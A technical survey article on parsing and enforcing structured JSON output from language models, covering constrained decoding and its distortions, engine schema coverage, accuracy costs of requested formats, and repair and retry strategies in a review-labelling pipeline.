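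Agreement between parsers is weaker evidence because it covers only replies that both can parse. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) studied copies of a model debating multiple-choice questions. Its main parser falls back on the last valid letter in a reply. A stricter parser without this fallback could label only 957 of 1,620 debates, and 55 of those (5.7%) changed category. The other 663 mostly involved long replies from Qwen models, where a last-letter rule is most likely to go wrong.

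A model that rereads replies can find answers that a pattern-based parser misses. MedVision's *LLM-judge output parsing*, the documentation for a benchmark about measuring structures in medical images, describes the most careful design. The benchmark's parser accepts an answer only between two answer tags. A second model, the open-weight Gemma-4-31B, then rereads every reply without seeing the image or the correct answer, and must quote the sentence that contains the answer. The program finds that quotation in the original reply and reads the digits from there, so a number that the second model invented can't enter the results.

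| Task | Replies | Readable by strict parser | Readable after rereading | Highest strict rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour or lesion size | 43,938 | 77.0% | 89.7% | Llama-3.2-11B, 85% |
| Angle or distance | 37,080 | 73.8% | 90.1% | Qwen2.5-VL-32B, 90.8% |
| Detection | 415,278 | 93.4% | 98.4% | GLM-4.6V, 40.0% |

The middle columns match the parser's rejection rates, so they measure whether a reply has a readable answer, not whether the answer is right, although they are labelled "success" in the documentation. For Llama-3.2-11B on tumours, the share of replies with a readable answer rose from 14.5% to 97.9%.

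MedVision publishes the strict and reread results side by side and stores one of four outcomes for each reply: answer in the expected format, answer in another format, no answer stated, or undetermined. About 0.4% of replies are undetermined, which is the re-reader's failure rate. MedVision always keeps an answer that the strict parser found, even if the parser picked the wrong number. The re-reader also processes those replies, so its agreement with the parser on them can be used to test both without extra processing.

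Requiring quotations guards against invented text, but a re-reader can still misread the text, for example by quoting an intermediate measurement instead of the final one. Choosing a category from a quotation takes more interpretation than copying a number. *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (2026) describes several models that correctly quoted a statement that the malaria parasite is a single-celled organism, then labelled the experiment "cell-based" instead of "organism-based". A team that uses a re-reader should require the quotation to contain one of the two labels, and leave the row empty if it doesn't.

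Different checkers also give different results on the same traces. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) used pattern matching and three models to check 1,000 reasoning traces about money laundering. On one step, the share that passed ranged from 73.9% with Claude Opus 4.7 to 83.5% with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and was 80.4% with pattern matching. The checking models' text window cut off 400 of the traces, so truncation can affect the checker as well as the model being checked.

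Rereading isn't exactly repeatable either, even with greedy decoding on the same hardware, so MedVision tells users to keep the re-reader's saved output. The full job takes about 13 hours on two high-end GPUs. For the shop's 50,000 short replies, it would be practical to run two parsers on everything, run a re-reader on the failures and a sample of the successes, and have people check only random samples from each group.

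## Does forcing the format during generation solve the problem?

The checks in the last section find format errors after the model has made them. Constrained decoding prevents many of these errors by blocking every token that would break the schema. It changes how the serving software picks each token, not the model's parameters.

### How masking works

Before generation starts, a grammar engine such as XGrammar, Outlines or Guidance compiles the schema into an automaton, which has a current state and a list of the characters that may follow in that state. A fixed set of states is enough for the shop's flat record, but deeply nested objects also need a stack to track which braces and brackets are still open.

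At each step, the engine works out which tokens are legal. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) defines a token v as legal after the text x if x, v and some continuation y together form a complete, valid reply.

Suppose the model has just opened the quotation mark for the "label" value. Tokens such as "complaint", "comp" and "not" are legal because each can still lead to a permitted label, but "Product" is not. The check can be complicated because tokens don't always line up with the parts of a record. For example, a single token that contains two closing braces is legal only if both the inner and the outer object already have all their required fields. The engine has to check every token in the vocabulary, which has about 128,000 tokens in Llama 3 and 262,000 in Gemma 3.

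The software then masks the illegal tokens by setting their probabilities to zero, and renormalizes the rest so that they add up to 1:

New probability of a legal token = old probability ÷ sum of the old probabilities of all legal tokens

If the model assigns "complaint" 50%, "product" 30% and "not" 20%, masking removes "product", which raises "complaint" to 71% (0.5/0.7) and "not" to 29%. The software picks a token, the automaton moves to its next state, and this repeats until the record is complete. Moonshot's "Enforcer" for Kimi K2 applies the same technique to tool calls.

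### Why masking can change the answer

Masking allows only tokens that can still lead to a valid ending, but it doesn't account for how likely the model is to write one. Suppose the model's first token is A with a probability of 0.9 or B with a probability of 0.1, and the format allows both. Without masking, the model would reach a valid ending 1% of the time after A and every time after B. With masking, the model still picks A 90% of the time and is then forced into one of A's rare valid endings.

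The alternative is to condition on a valid whole reply, which means keeping the model's own probabilities but counting only the replies that turn out valid:

Probability of A given a valid reply = (0.9 × 0.01) ÷ (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.009 ÷ 0.109 ≈ 8%

The same thing can happen with labels. Suppose the model starts with "complaint" 40% of the time and "not" 60% of the time, and after "not" it continues with "a complaint" only 5% of the time and nearly always with "sure" otherwise. Masking allows "not", blocks "sure" and forces "a complaint", so the shop stores "not a complaint" for 60% of such reviews. Conditioning on a permitted label would give "not a complaint" a probability of 0.03/0.43, or 7%. The stored label is valid but hides the fact that the model would usually have written "not sure" without the mask. Adding "unclear" to the permitted labels would give the model a way to express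 that uncertainty.

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the distortion with strings of five binary digits. Its grammar allows 00000 and all 16 strings that start with 1. A model with no preference among digits should produce each of the 17 valid strings equally often, but masking produces 00000 half the time.

The exact correction multiplies each legal token's probability by the chance that the model, continuing without a mask, would produce a valid reply. Nobody can calculate that chance exactly for a real model and grammar, so Özgü and colleagues train a small model to estimate it from the engine's state. On formal expressions and database queries, the versions that used all of this information produced output four to five times closer to the conditioned distribution than masking did, as measured by a standard divergence, and took at most 25% longer. A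 slower method is to generate whole replies without a mask and discard the invalid ones, which gives the conditioned distribution directly. In the example with A and B, this would take about nine attempts per valid reply.

Conditioning on the required format preserves more of the model's original probabilities, but those probabilities can still favour wrong answers. If the model's wrong answers follow the format more often than its right ones, conditioning makes wrong answers more likely.

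### What the guarantee covers

The record will parse and fit the schema if the engine enforces every schema rule and the model finishes its reply, but either condition can fail.

The mask can't make the model finish before the length limit. A string field with no maximum length can run on until the software cuts it off, leaving invalid JSON. *Stay Within Your Bounds* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a model keeps opening nested objects and lists because the mask allows each new one and doesn't force it to start closing them. Raising the limit from 120 to 4,096 tokens did little or nothing to increase the share of replies that fitted the schema. Capping the length of every field in the schema reduces the risk, provided that the engine enforces the caps.

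Some rules involve several fields, such as a shop's rule that a refund amount is required only when the label is "complaint". JSON Schema can express that rule, though an engine may not support it. JSON Schema cannot express the rule that an invoice's total must equal the sum of its items, or that a delivery date must follow the order date, so ordinary code has to check these afterwards. Nor can a schema be used to check whether the label given to a particular review is correct.

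### How much of a schema the engines enforce

*JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested six engines in January 2025 on a collection of 9,558 schemas, most of them from real software. It defines three kinds of coverage. A schema has declared coverage if the engine accepts it without an error, and empirical coverage if the resulting record also passes a separate validator. True coverage means that the engine allows exactly the records that the schema allows, but the paper didn't measure this because it is hard to check in practice. The tests used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with greedy decoding to generate one record per schema, with limits of 40 seconds to compile the schema and another 40 to generate the record. The table gives empirical coverage in percent for four open-source engines and for the model without an engine.

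| Schemas | No engine | Guidance | llama.cpp | Outlines | XGrammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 90 | 96 | 95 | 95 | 93 |
| GitHub, 10–30 fields | 65 | 86 | 75 | 59 | 79 |
| GitHub, 30–100 fields | 38 | 69 | 57 | 29 | 52 |
| GitHub, 100–500 fields | 13 | 41 | 39 | 3 | 28 |
| Kubernetes settings | 56 | 91 | 76 | 57 | 7 |

All four engines handled simple function calls well, and none managed half of the largest schemas. Outlines often did worse than no engine at all, mainly because it ran out of time. Rules about the number of items in a list could take it from 40 seconds to 10 minutes. Guidance did best in most rows and was also fast, at 6 to 9 milliseconds per token against 15 to 17 without constraints, because it fills in stretches of text that have only one legal form without running the model. (The benchmark's code sits in the Guidance project's own repository, so the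 comparison isn't from a neutral party.)

An engine that can't enforce a rule may reject the schema or accept it and ignore the rule. OpenAI's closed service accepted only 9% of the schemas with 100 to 500 fields, but returned a valid record for every one it accepted. Of these same schemas, XGrammar accepted 69% and produced a valid record for 28%. The official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories of rules, showed the same difference. XGrammar failed to compile something in only three categories but let invalid records through in 38. Guidance failed to compile something in 25 categories but let invalid records through in only one.

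Silently ignoring a rule is worse than rejecting the schema, because the developer learns of a rejection before the run but wrongly trusts that the engine is enforcing the ignored rule.

These results are nearly two years old, and the engines have since changed. But in *DConstrain*, Cao, Ma and colleagues (October 2026) found that the problem of ignored rules persists. They took 305 schemas that their own compiler had rejected because of rules that combine several sub-schemas. XGrammar 0.2.8 accepted 298 of them, even in strict mode. For 124, a search found a complete JSON text that XGrammar allowed but the schema forbade. For example, one schema required an object, but XGrammar allowed a bare 0.

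Cao and colleagues tested only schemas that their own compiler had rejected, so 124 of 305 isn't a general failure rate. Their search was also limited, so it may have missed other violations, and it tested what the engine would allow rather than what a model would write. In a more ordinary setting, *STAGE* (2026), a project on turning text into JSON, found that XGrammar rejected 53 of the project's 851 test schemas because they used unsupported rules, such as a ban on duplicate items in a list.

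Engines can also be too strict. A finite automaton for an object with k required fields in any order needs at least 2^k states, which is more than a million for 20 fields. Some decoders avoid this by fixing the field order, which blocks valid records that the model might otherwise generate. Cao and colleagues measured the effect on DiffusionGemma, a model that fills in many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. Its tool-calling accuracy was 37.3% with a fixed order and 81.6% when any order was allowed. Models that write from left to right may be less sensitive to field order, but the result is a reason for prompts to describe fields in the order the engine enforces.

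Two engines can also produce different records from the same schema, even when both follow it. *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025) points out that JSON Schema doesn't specify where spaces and line breaks go, but models are sensitive to them. In its tests, Llama 3 scored 0.73 with Outlines and 0.69 with XGrammar, while another model scored higher with XGrammar than with Outlines.

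A pipeline should therefore run its validator on constrained output too. Before the run, the developer can also check that the engine blocks a few invalid records.

### A judge with unreadable verdicts

Constrained decoding can remove nearly all parse failures when the answers come from a small, fixed set. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) used models as judges that compared two answers and returned "A", "B" or "tie". In a pilot with 80 prompts, where the judges wrote their verdicts as ordinary text, the parser failed on about 24% of replies from Google's closed model Gemini 2.5 Pro and almost none from Claude Haiku 4.5.

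Ayyagari traced the failures to replies that were cut off at the 4,096-token limit before they reached the verdict. Explanations in this task normally take a few hundred tokens, and Ayyagari attributes the long ones to the model repeating itself. The judge also had the smallest reasoning budget it accepts, which probably contributed.

The main study required a record with an explanation followed by a verdict. Google's interface enforced the schema for Gemini, and the Claude judges had to submit their verdicts through a tool call. At least 99.8% of verdicts were valid for every judge on every benchmark. The two figures come from different runs, and the main study kept the text parser as a fallback, so enforcement may not explain the whole difference. It's also unclear why enforcement stopped the repetition, because repeated text inside the explanation would still be valid JSON.

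Putting the label first protects it from truncation, as in the blender example, but putting the explanation first lets the model use the explanation to choose the label. Ayyagari put the explanation first, which is reasonable for difficult comparisons if the length limit is generous.

### Whether the forced record is right

*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five small open-weight models on 14 tasks, such as reading a receipt or calling a function. With either of two constrained decoding engines, every record fitted its schema. The table's other columns give a score for content, where 1 is perfect.

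| Model | Valid without an engine (%) | Content, no engine | Content, Outlines | Content, XGrammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 78.6 | 0.771 | 0.929 | 0.986 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.6 | 0.777 | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 92.9 | 0.871 | 0.929 | 0.943 |
| Phi-4-mini | 92.9 | 0.929 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-4B | 100 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

Enforcing the format improved the content when the only mistake was in the format. Two models had written the prices on a receipt as text instead of numbers. The mask forced them to write numbers, and the numbers were correct. Enforcement didn't help when a model misunderstood the task. One prompt required a web search and an email, but Qwen3-0.6B made only the search, and the schema allowed a single call. Llama-3.2-1B made both calls under XGrammar and got full marks, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." With only 14 tasks, one failure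 changes the validity rate by seven percentage points, so the examples are more informative than the percentages.

*STAGE* found a small loss of accuracy in a larger test. Without enforcement, Qwen3-4B returned unparsable JSON only 0.1% of the time. Enforcing the schema with XGrammar raised the share of records that fitted it from 92.1% to 95.2%, but the share of exactly correct records fell from 38.4% to 34.3%, and the accuracy of values fell from 69.1% to 66.9%. LLMStructBench, covered earlier, showed a similar shift from parse failures to value errors. Enforcement is most useful for models that often break the format, but it does little for models that rarely do and may make them somewhat less accurate.

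### The Format Tax

Neither of those comparisons shows what it costs to ask for a format in the first place. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated this cost from the cost of enforcement. They tested six open-weight and four closed models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles and writing. The models answered freely or in one of four formats: JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX (a typesetting language). The format tax is the difference:

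Format tax = accuracy with free answers − accuracy with formatted answers

A correct answer counted even if the reply broke the format, so the tax doesn't include parse failures. The table gives average accuracy on the three reasoning tasks, with the models' separate reasoning mode off. The last two columns show the change from free answers in percentage points, averaged over formats.

| Model | Free answers (%) | Format requested | Format requested and enforced |
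|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1 | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5 | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 72.7 | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 67.7 | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9 | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 56.2 | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5-nano (closed) | 61.9 | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano (closed) | 70.8 | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (closed) | 78.6 | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (closed) | 72.9 | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

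All six open models lost accuracy on average with formatted output. Across the six, accuracy was 61.5% with free answers, 57.3% when the prompt requested a format, and 55.7% when the engine also enforced it. Requesting a format therefore lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Lee and colleagues also found a significant effect in 39 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and in 36 of those the effect was already present without enforcement. Adding examples or a schema description to the prompt left most of the loss in place.

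They conclude that the models lose performance "at the prompt—not the decoder". That holds for the averages, but it understates the decoder's share of the loss in the case closest to most pipelines. On mathematics in JSON, the open models lost an average of 6.6 points when asked for the format and another 4.3 when it was enforced. SmolLM3-3B lost 11.9 points without enforcement and 22.8 with it. Each test also had only 198 to 500 questions, with one sampled answer per question, so many real effects of one or two points would not have reached statistical significance.

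The loss from enforcement has to be weighed against the records it saves. Only 65.0% of the open models' JSON replies were valid without enforcement, compared with 96.2% with it. If validity and correctness were unrelated, about 37% of replies would be both valid and correct without enforcement, and about 52% with it. A pipeline with a strict parser would do better with enforcement on, despite the lower accuracy. (Even with enforcement, not every reply was valid. The limit of 8,192 tokens may account for some of the rest.)

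The most likely cause of the drop in accuracy is that requesting a format changes how much the model writes before it answers. Formatted replies were shorter than free-form ones 71% of the time, with a median difference of 162 tokens. Correct answers became wrong most often when the format changed the reply's length the most, in either direction, whether or not the engine enforced the format. Some of those answers would have changed anyway, because the models sampled at temperature 1.

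Writing quality also fell, with Qwen3-8B scoring 13.7 points lower when it wrote in LaTeX. The judge's scores changed little after the researchers removed the LaTeX commands, so the prose itself was worse.

Three of the four closed models lost almost no accuracy when the prompt only requested a format, and they often gained some, especially on the logic puzzles. GPT-5-nano, the oldest of the four, still lost accuracy. GPT-5.4-nano's large loss in the last column comes from formats other than JSON. With enforced XML, it often wrote a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" in the answer field, and its mathematics score fell by 59 points. With enforced JSON, its mathematics score was slightly higher than with free answers. Lee and colleagues suggest that its training on structured output concentrated on JSON.

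These three models show that the tax on structured output is avoidable. Their developers haven't published enough to tell whether format training, other training or size made the difference, so how to remove the tax is still unclear. The open models in the study have at most 32 billion parameters, so the tax may be smaller in larger or newer open models.

### The earlier dispute

*Let Me Speak Freely?*, a 2024 study by Tam and colleagues, reported that format restrictions lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks. Will Kurt replied the same year that poor prompts, missing context and badly designed schemas had caused the drop.

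Geng and colleagues reran three of the tasks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Kurt's prompts. Without an engine to enforce the format, the model's accuracy was 50.7% on joining the last letters of several names, 52.6% on tracking objects as people swapped them, and 80.1% on school mathematics problems. With the four engines, it ranged from 51.2% to 54.0%, 52.6% to 55.9%, and 81.6% to 83.8%, respectively. No engine lowered accuracy on any task, and Guidance raised it by about three points on each.

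This result conflicts with *The Format Tax* less than it seems to. The schema put a "reasoning" field before the "answer" field, and the test compared JSON with and without enforcement, so it couldn't detect whether asking for JSON lowers accuracy. Scoring may also matter. Lee and colleagues gave credit for correct answers in replies with broken formatting, and a stricter scorer would count those answers as wrong, which would make enforcement look better. Kurt's point about prompts explains at most part of the 2024 drop, since Lee and colleagues still found a drop in accuracy after adding schemas and examples.

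### Answering first and formatting second

The most reliable remedy in *The Format Tax* was to use two calls. The model first answers with no mention of a format, then puts that answer into the required form in a second call, with or without enforcement. Compared with a single call, this significantly improved 42 of the 72 combinations and worsened two, with an average gain of 6.8 points. Turning on the model's reasoning mode produced a larger average gain, 9.2 points, but worsened 11 combinations. It also didn't help with writing, where two calls recovered part of the loss.

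The second call can affect accuracy as well as format. On the science questions, Qwen3-8B scored 5 points below its free answers with one call and 7 points above them with two. Reformatting alone can't correct a wrong answer, so the second call must sometimes have supplied or changed an answer, or clarified one that the scorer had missed. It can also lose answers. When Qwen3-8B converted its puzzle solutions to LaTeX with a grammar but no examples in the prompt, it scored 36 points below its free answers. With examples instead, it scored slightly above them. A pipeline that makes two calls should save both replies so that someone can check whether the label changed between them.

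All these tasks involve reasoning or writing, and Lee and colleagues warn that the harm may be smaller for simple extraction. *CienaLLM* (Vela-Tambo, Gracia and Dominguez-Castro, 2025) tested a task much closer to the shop's. Twelve open-weight models read Spanish news articles about drought and filled in four yes-or-no fields for whether the drought had affected agriculture, livestock, water resources or energy. The prompt requested JSON, but no engine enforced the format. The table averages many combinations of model and prompt.

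| | One call | Two calls |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that failed to parse | 4.0% | 0.7% |
| F1 on parsed replies | 0.803 | 0.808 |
| Time per article | 10.2 s | 16.1 s |

The second call removed most of the format errors but did not significantly change accuracy. This fits the warning about extraction, because recognizing a mention of dead livestock takes little reasoning that a format could disrupt. But the F1 scores exclude replies that failed to parse, so they don't measure any effect on those articles.

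The gain in reliability from a second call also varied by model. With one call, the small Llama models failed on up to about 19% of articles, while the Gemma and Qwen models nearly always returned valid JSON. For Gemma and Qwen, a second call would increase the running time by more than half with almost no gain in reliability. Where an engine supports the schema, enforcing it can prevent most of the same parse failures with one call, so for simple labels a second call is worthwhile only if it improves the answers.

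### Field names as instructions

A schema's field names also affect the answer. The engine forces the model to write each name before its value, so the model generates the value with that name in its context. Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, tested this on seven open-weight models with XGrammar and greedy decoding. The record had an answer field and a reasoning field, which Le named either "steps" or "Solve the problem step by step, showing all reasoning and intermediate steps". The long name could appear in the enforced schema, in the copy of the schema in the prompt, or in both. These are the percentages of correct answers on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems.

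| Model | "Steps" in both | Long name enforced only | Long name in prompt only | Long name in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 75.1 | 79.4 | 77.6 | 73.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.3 | 89.1 | 84.2 | 88.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.4 | 69.8 | 77.0 | 76.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 87.6 | 89.8 | 88.9 | 91.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4 | 15.4 | 13.7 | 23.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.5 | 48.5 | 63.5 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5 | 76.4 | 82.2 | 82.8 |

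Changing only the enforced name raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 7.8 points and lowered Llama-3.2-3B's by 12. On a harder set of 500 mathematics problems, most of the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. The clearest exception was R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, whose score fell from 41.8% to 24.0% when only the enforced name changed.

When only the enforced field name is long, the prompt describes one name and the engine forces another, and this mismatch may have hurt some models. Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, the two models that lost accuracy this way on GSM8K, did better than the baseline when the long name appeared in both places. Qwen2.5-3B was an exception, doing best with the mismatch and worst with the long name in both. The safest starting point is to use the same names in the prompt and the enforced schema. Renaming a field, for example from "reason" to "evidence from the review",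 changes the text the model reads before it writes the value, so it needs the same retest as a new prompt.

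## How much do repair, retries and format training recover?

Some servers don't offer constrained decoding, and some replies fail even with it, so a pipeline also needs a way to handle failed replies. This table lists the remedies in the order a pipeline should try them, from the one that changes least to the one that can change most.

| Remedy | What it does | What it can change without raising an error |
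|---|---|---|
| Strip the wrapper | removes a code fence | loses a warning written outside the fence |
| Extract the JSON | keeps only the text inside matching braces | stores a draft when the reply also contains a correction |
| Fix the syntax | adds missing braces, quotes or commas | makes a cut-off value look complete |
| Ask the same model again | generates a new reply | any value, including the label |
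| Ask another model to rewrite | turns the text into a record | moves values between fields or invents missing ones |

If a reply contains two JSON records, the parser has to select one. The parser in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* takes the first. *STEMGym* (2026), a benchmark of decision-making in electron microscopy, uses a parser that takes a fenced block if there is one and otherwise takes the last record. Taking the last record avoids storing an earlier draft, but stores the wrong record if the model adds an example of the format after its answer.

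Repairing syntax can introduce false data. If the shop's schema also had a refund amount and a reply was cut off after the 4 in 450, adding a closing brace would produce a valid record with a refund of 4. Closing a truncated list also hides the fact that items are missing. It's safer to add braces only when the finish reason shows that the model stopped by itself.

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) combines several of these remedies in one program. The program trims the text outside the outermost braces and adds missing braces. If that fails, it calls the model again, with a default limit of ten tries. If every try fails, it can record "GREEN" as the agent's choice and put an error message in the "reasoning" field, which lets an analyst find the invented answers. The study's main model, a version of Llama 4, never triggered this fallback.

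A repair can also be deliberately narrow. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) tested models in a game between a hider and a seeker. Its parser could recover an action from broken JSON only if the reply contained exactly one complete "final_action" field. The open-weight model Qwen3.6 needed this repair in 24 of 5,000 decisions in one set of games, and the program never had to choose a random action for it. The researchers couldn't apply a better parser to the saved replies afterwards, as they could in a labelling pipeline, because each action affects what happens next in the game.

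### From 3 of 20 replies to 20 of 20

Extending a parser can recover a lot of output from a small open-weight model. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked models to imagine a traveller of a given age and education and return a JSON list of destinations with probabilities. Their first parser tried to read the text between square brackets as JSON. It succeeded on only 3 of 20 replies from Llama-3.1-8B, and on 6 of 20 in a second test. Some replies scattered small JSON objects through a travel plan, some gave the probabilities in ordinary text, and some reached the 1,024-token limit.

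The researchers added two fallbacks to the parser, which now collects any JSON-like objects that contain airport fields and, if it finds none, searches for phrases such as "Travel Probability: 0.15". They also raised the token limit to 4,096. With these changes, the parser read all 20 replies in both tests.

With only 20 replies, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 5% to 36% for 3 of 20 and from about 84% to 100% for 20 of 20. The improvement is much too large to be due to chance, but the new parser could still fail on one reply in ten. Some of the gain probably came from the higher token limit, which the study doesn't separate from the parser change.

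The three replies that parsed at first listed 13.0 destinations on average, compared with 23.9 after the changes. One likely reason is that a short list is more likely to finish within 1,024 tokens. Someone who kept only those three replies would have underestimated the number of destinations the model lists by about half.

The parser then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, which can hide the fact that it recovered only some of them. If a model gives ten destinations 10% each and the parser finds only six, it stores each of those as 16.7%. Checking the total before rescaling wouldn't reliably reveal the loss, because this model's own totals were often wrong, with a median of 1.29.

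### Nine closed models and 1,126 failures

Choosing a remedy requires knowing why replies fail, and Verma gives the most detailed account. All nine models in that study are closed, and open-weight models might fail in other ways. The task had three steps, each with its own schema. When a reply failed validation, the program sent the error message back to the model and asked again, up to three times.

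If every reply counts as an attempt, 1,126 of 3,997 attempts (28.2%) failed. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 878 of the failures, and the other eight models together failed on 9.3% of their attempts. A program assigned each failure one main cause.

| Main cause | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Code fence | 681 | 60.5% |
| Length limit broken | 263 | 23.4% |
| Identifier breaks its naming pattern | 126 | 11.2% |
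| Reply mirrors the schema | 38 | 3.4% |
| Prose before the JSON | 9 | 0.8% |
| Unlisted value | 8 | 0.7% |
| Other invalid JSON | 1 | 0.1% |

The program could also record missing fields, out-of-range numbers and contradictions between fields, but none of these was ever the main cause. The models differed greatly in how they failed.

| Model | Attempts that failed | Most common cause | Share of the model's failures |
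|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.1% | code fence | 72.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 21.4% | code fence | 61.2% |
| GPT-4o | 16.0% | mirrored schema | 72.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.7% | length limit | 64.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.6% | naming pattern | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5.3% | naming pattern | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.9% | length limit | 76.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.1% | naming pattern | 72.7% |
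| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.5% | naming pattern | 88.9% |

GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o-mini failed at similar rates for three different reasons, and stripping code fences would have helped none of them. (The shares for the last four models rest on 9 to 14 failures each.)

For Sonnet 4.6, the best remedy may be to loosen the schema's length limits. Most of its overlong replies were only slightly too long, such as notes of 251 to 315 characters where the limit was 250. Verma checked the same stored replies against looser limits, and all 18 length failures passed, which lowered the failure rate from 15.7% to 5.6%. This works only if the next program in the pipeline can accept longer text.

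The recorded cause can also lead to the wrong fix. The naming pattern limited both an identifier's characters and its length, so a "pattern" failure might mean that the identifier was too long. When Verma allowed more kinds of characters, identifiers that began with a digit no longer failed, but overlong ones still did. A separate rule for length would give each problem its own error message.

### What a code fence can hide

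Removing the fence made 327 of the 681 fenced replies (48.0%) valid, including 37 of Sonnet 5's 41 but 290 of Haiku's 640. Of the 354 that remained invalid, 327 broke a length limit, 26 broke the naming pattern and one lacked a required field.

Hidden violations can also make a better prompt look harmful. In a small side test, Verma showed Haiku one example with a fence and one without. The share of replies with a fence fell from 49% to 25%, while the share that failed mainly on length rose from 14% to 23%. Including violations inside fences, about 37% of replies broke a length limit with either prompt, so the rise came from fewer fences hiding replies that were too long.

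### What the retries repaired

Of 2,896 first attempts, 75.7% were valid. Ignoring code fences would have raised that to 85.8%. Retries raised it to 99.1%, repairing 679 of the 704 failures, but Haiku needed 9.4 attempts per completed question, compared with a minimum of three.

When Haiku retried its 475 fenced first attempts, 240 were valid on the second attempt and 165 still had a fence. By the fourth attempt, 451 had passed. The other 24 all ended with a field over its length limit, and that field had been too long on every attempt, including the first.

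The error messages help explain why those cases ran out of attempts. Because of the fence, the first message reported only invalid JSON. In 23 of the 24 cases, the second reply was fenced too and produced the same kind of message. The model therefore learned about the length limit from an error message only after its third attempt, with one attempt left. (The limit was in the schema in the prompt all along.)

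Verma suggests stripping the fence and validating the record before writing the retry message, so that the message can name the real violation. This would have changed 354 of the 1,101 retry messages, but Verma didn't test whether it would have repaired more replies. It might not always help, since GPT-4o-mini used up all its attempts on one answer even though every error message named the pattern it had broken.

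Every retry in the study also included an error message, so the study can't show how much the messages helped. Haiku ran at temperature zero, though, so retrying without the message would probably have produced another code fence nearly every time.

*StructuredRAG* (2024) similarly concluded that plain retries seemed unlikely to succeed, because three trials of its format tests gave consistent results. It proposed showing the model its failed reply along with the format instructions, which is close to what Verma later did, but did not test this. Plain retries work better when failures are rare and result from random sampling, as with gpt-oss's stray control tokens.

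Retries are often planned as if attempts were independent. If every review had an independent 5% chance of failing on each attempt, three retries would leave about six failures in a million reviews, but if the same 5% of reviews failed every time, all 50,000 failures would remain.

A count of final failures can't distinguish these cases. *STEMGym* reports only failures that remain after three attempts. The open-weight Llama 4 Scout had none, and Google's closed model Gemini 2.0 Flash had three in about 7,500 calls, one of them linked to a server error. *STEMGym* also describes some apparently truncated replies that were clean JSON its parser had mishandled. It's therefore worth reading a few failed replies before paying for more attempts.

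### Why a retry can change the label

A retry replaces the whole reply, so it can favour whichever answers are easier to format. Suppose the shop's model answers "complaint" 60% of the time on a borderline review and "not a complaint" 40% of the time. Half of the "complaint" replies have a reason longer than 200 characters, compared with a tenth of the others. Each attempt then has these chances:

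Valid "complaint" record: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30

Valid "not a complaint" record: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36

If the pipeline retries until a record passes, it stores "complaint" 45% of the time (0.30 ÷ 0.66). Every stored record is valid, but most are labelled "not a complaint" even though the model is more likely to choose "complaint".

Retrying with the same prompt until a reply is valid samples from the model's distribution of valid replies, which constrained decoding only approximates. Adding an error message to the prompt could shift the answers further in either direction. Verma checked only whether records fitted the schema, so we can't tell from the study whether the 679 repaired records kept their original content.

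A pipeline can measure how often retries change the label by using failed replies whose label is still readable, such as a record with an overlong reason. It would also need to rerun some prompts that produced valid replies, to see how often labels change without a format error. When the only error is an overlong reason, the pipeline could avoid the retry by keeping the label and cutting the reason to 200 characters in code.

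### Asking another model to rewrite the reply

Two-pass formatting can use a separate model for the second pass, to convert a failed or free-form reply into a record. In *SLOT*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned (further trained) three small open-weight models for this job on examples of texts, schemas and correct records. The best was Mistral-7B. These are its average scores on five test sets, in percent.

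| Set-up | Valid records | Content similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement with XGrammar, no fine-tuning | 92.2 | 80.2 |
| Fine-tuning only | 98.2 | 92.9 |
| Fine-tuning and XGrammar | 99.5 | 94.0 |
| Fine-tuning and Outlines | 93.7 | 87.4 |

Fine-tuning improved content far more than validity. Adding XGrammar gave a small further improvement, but adding Outlines lowered both scores, mainly on the most deeply nested schemas, where it often timed out.

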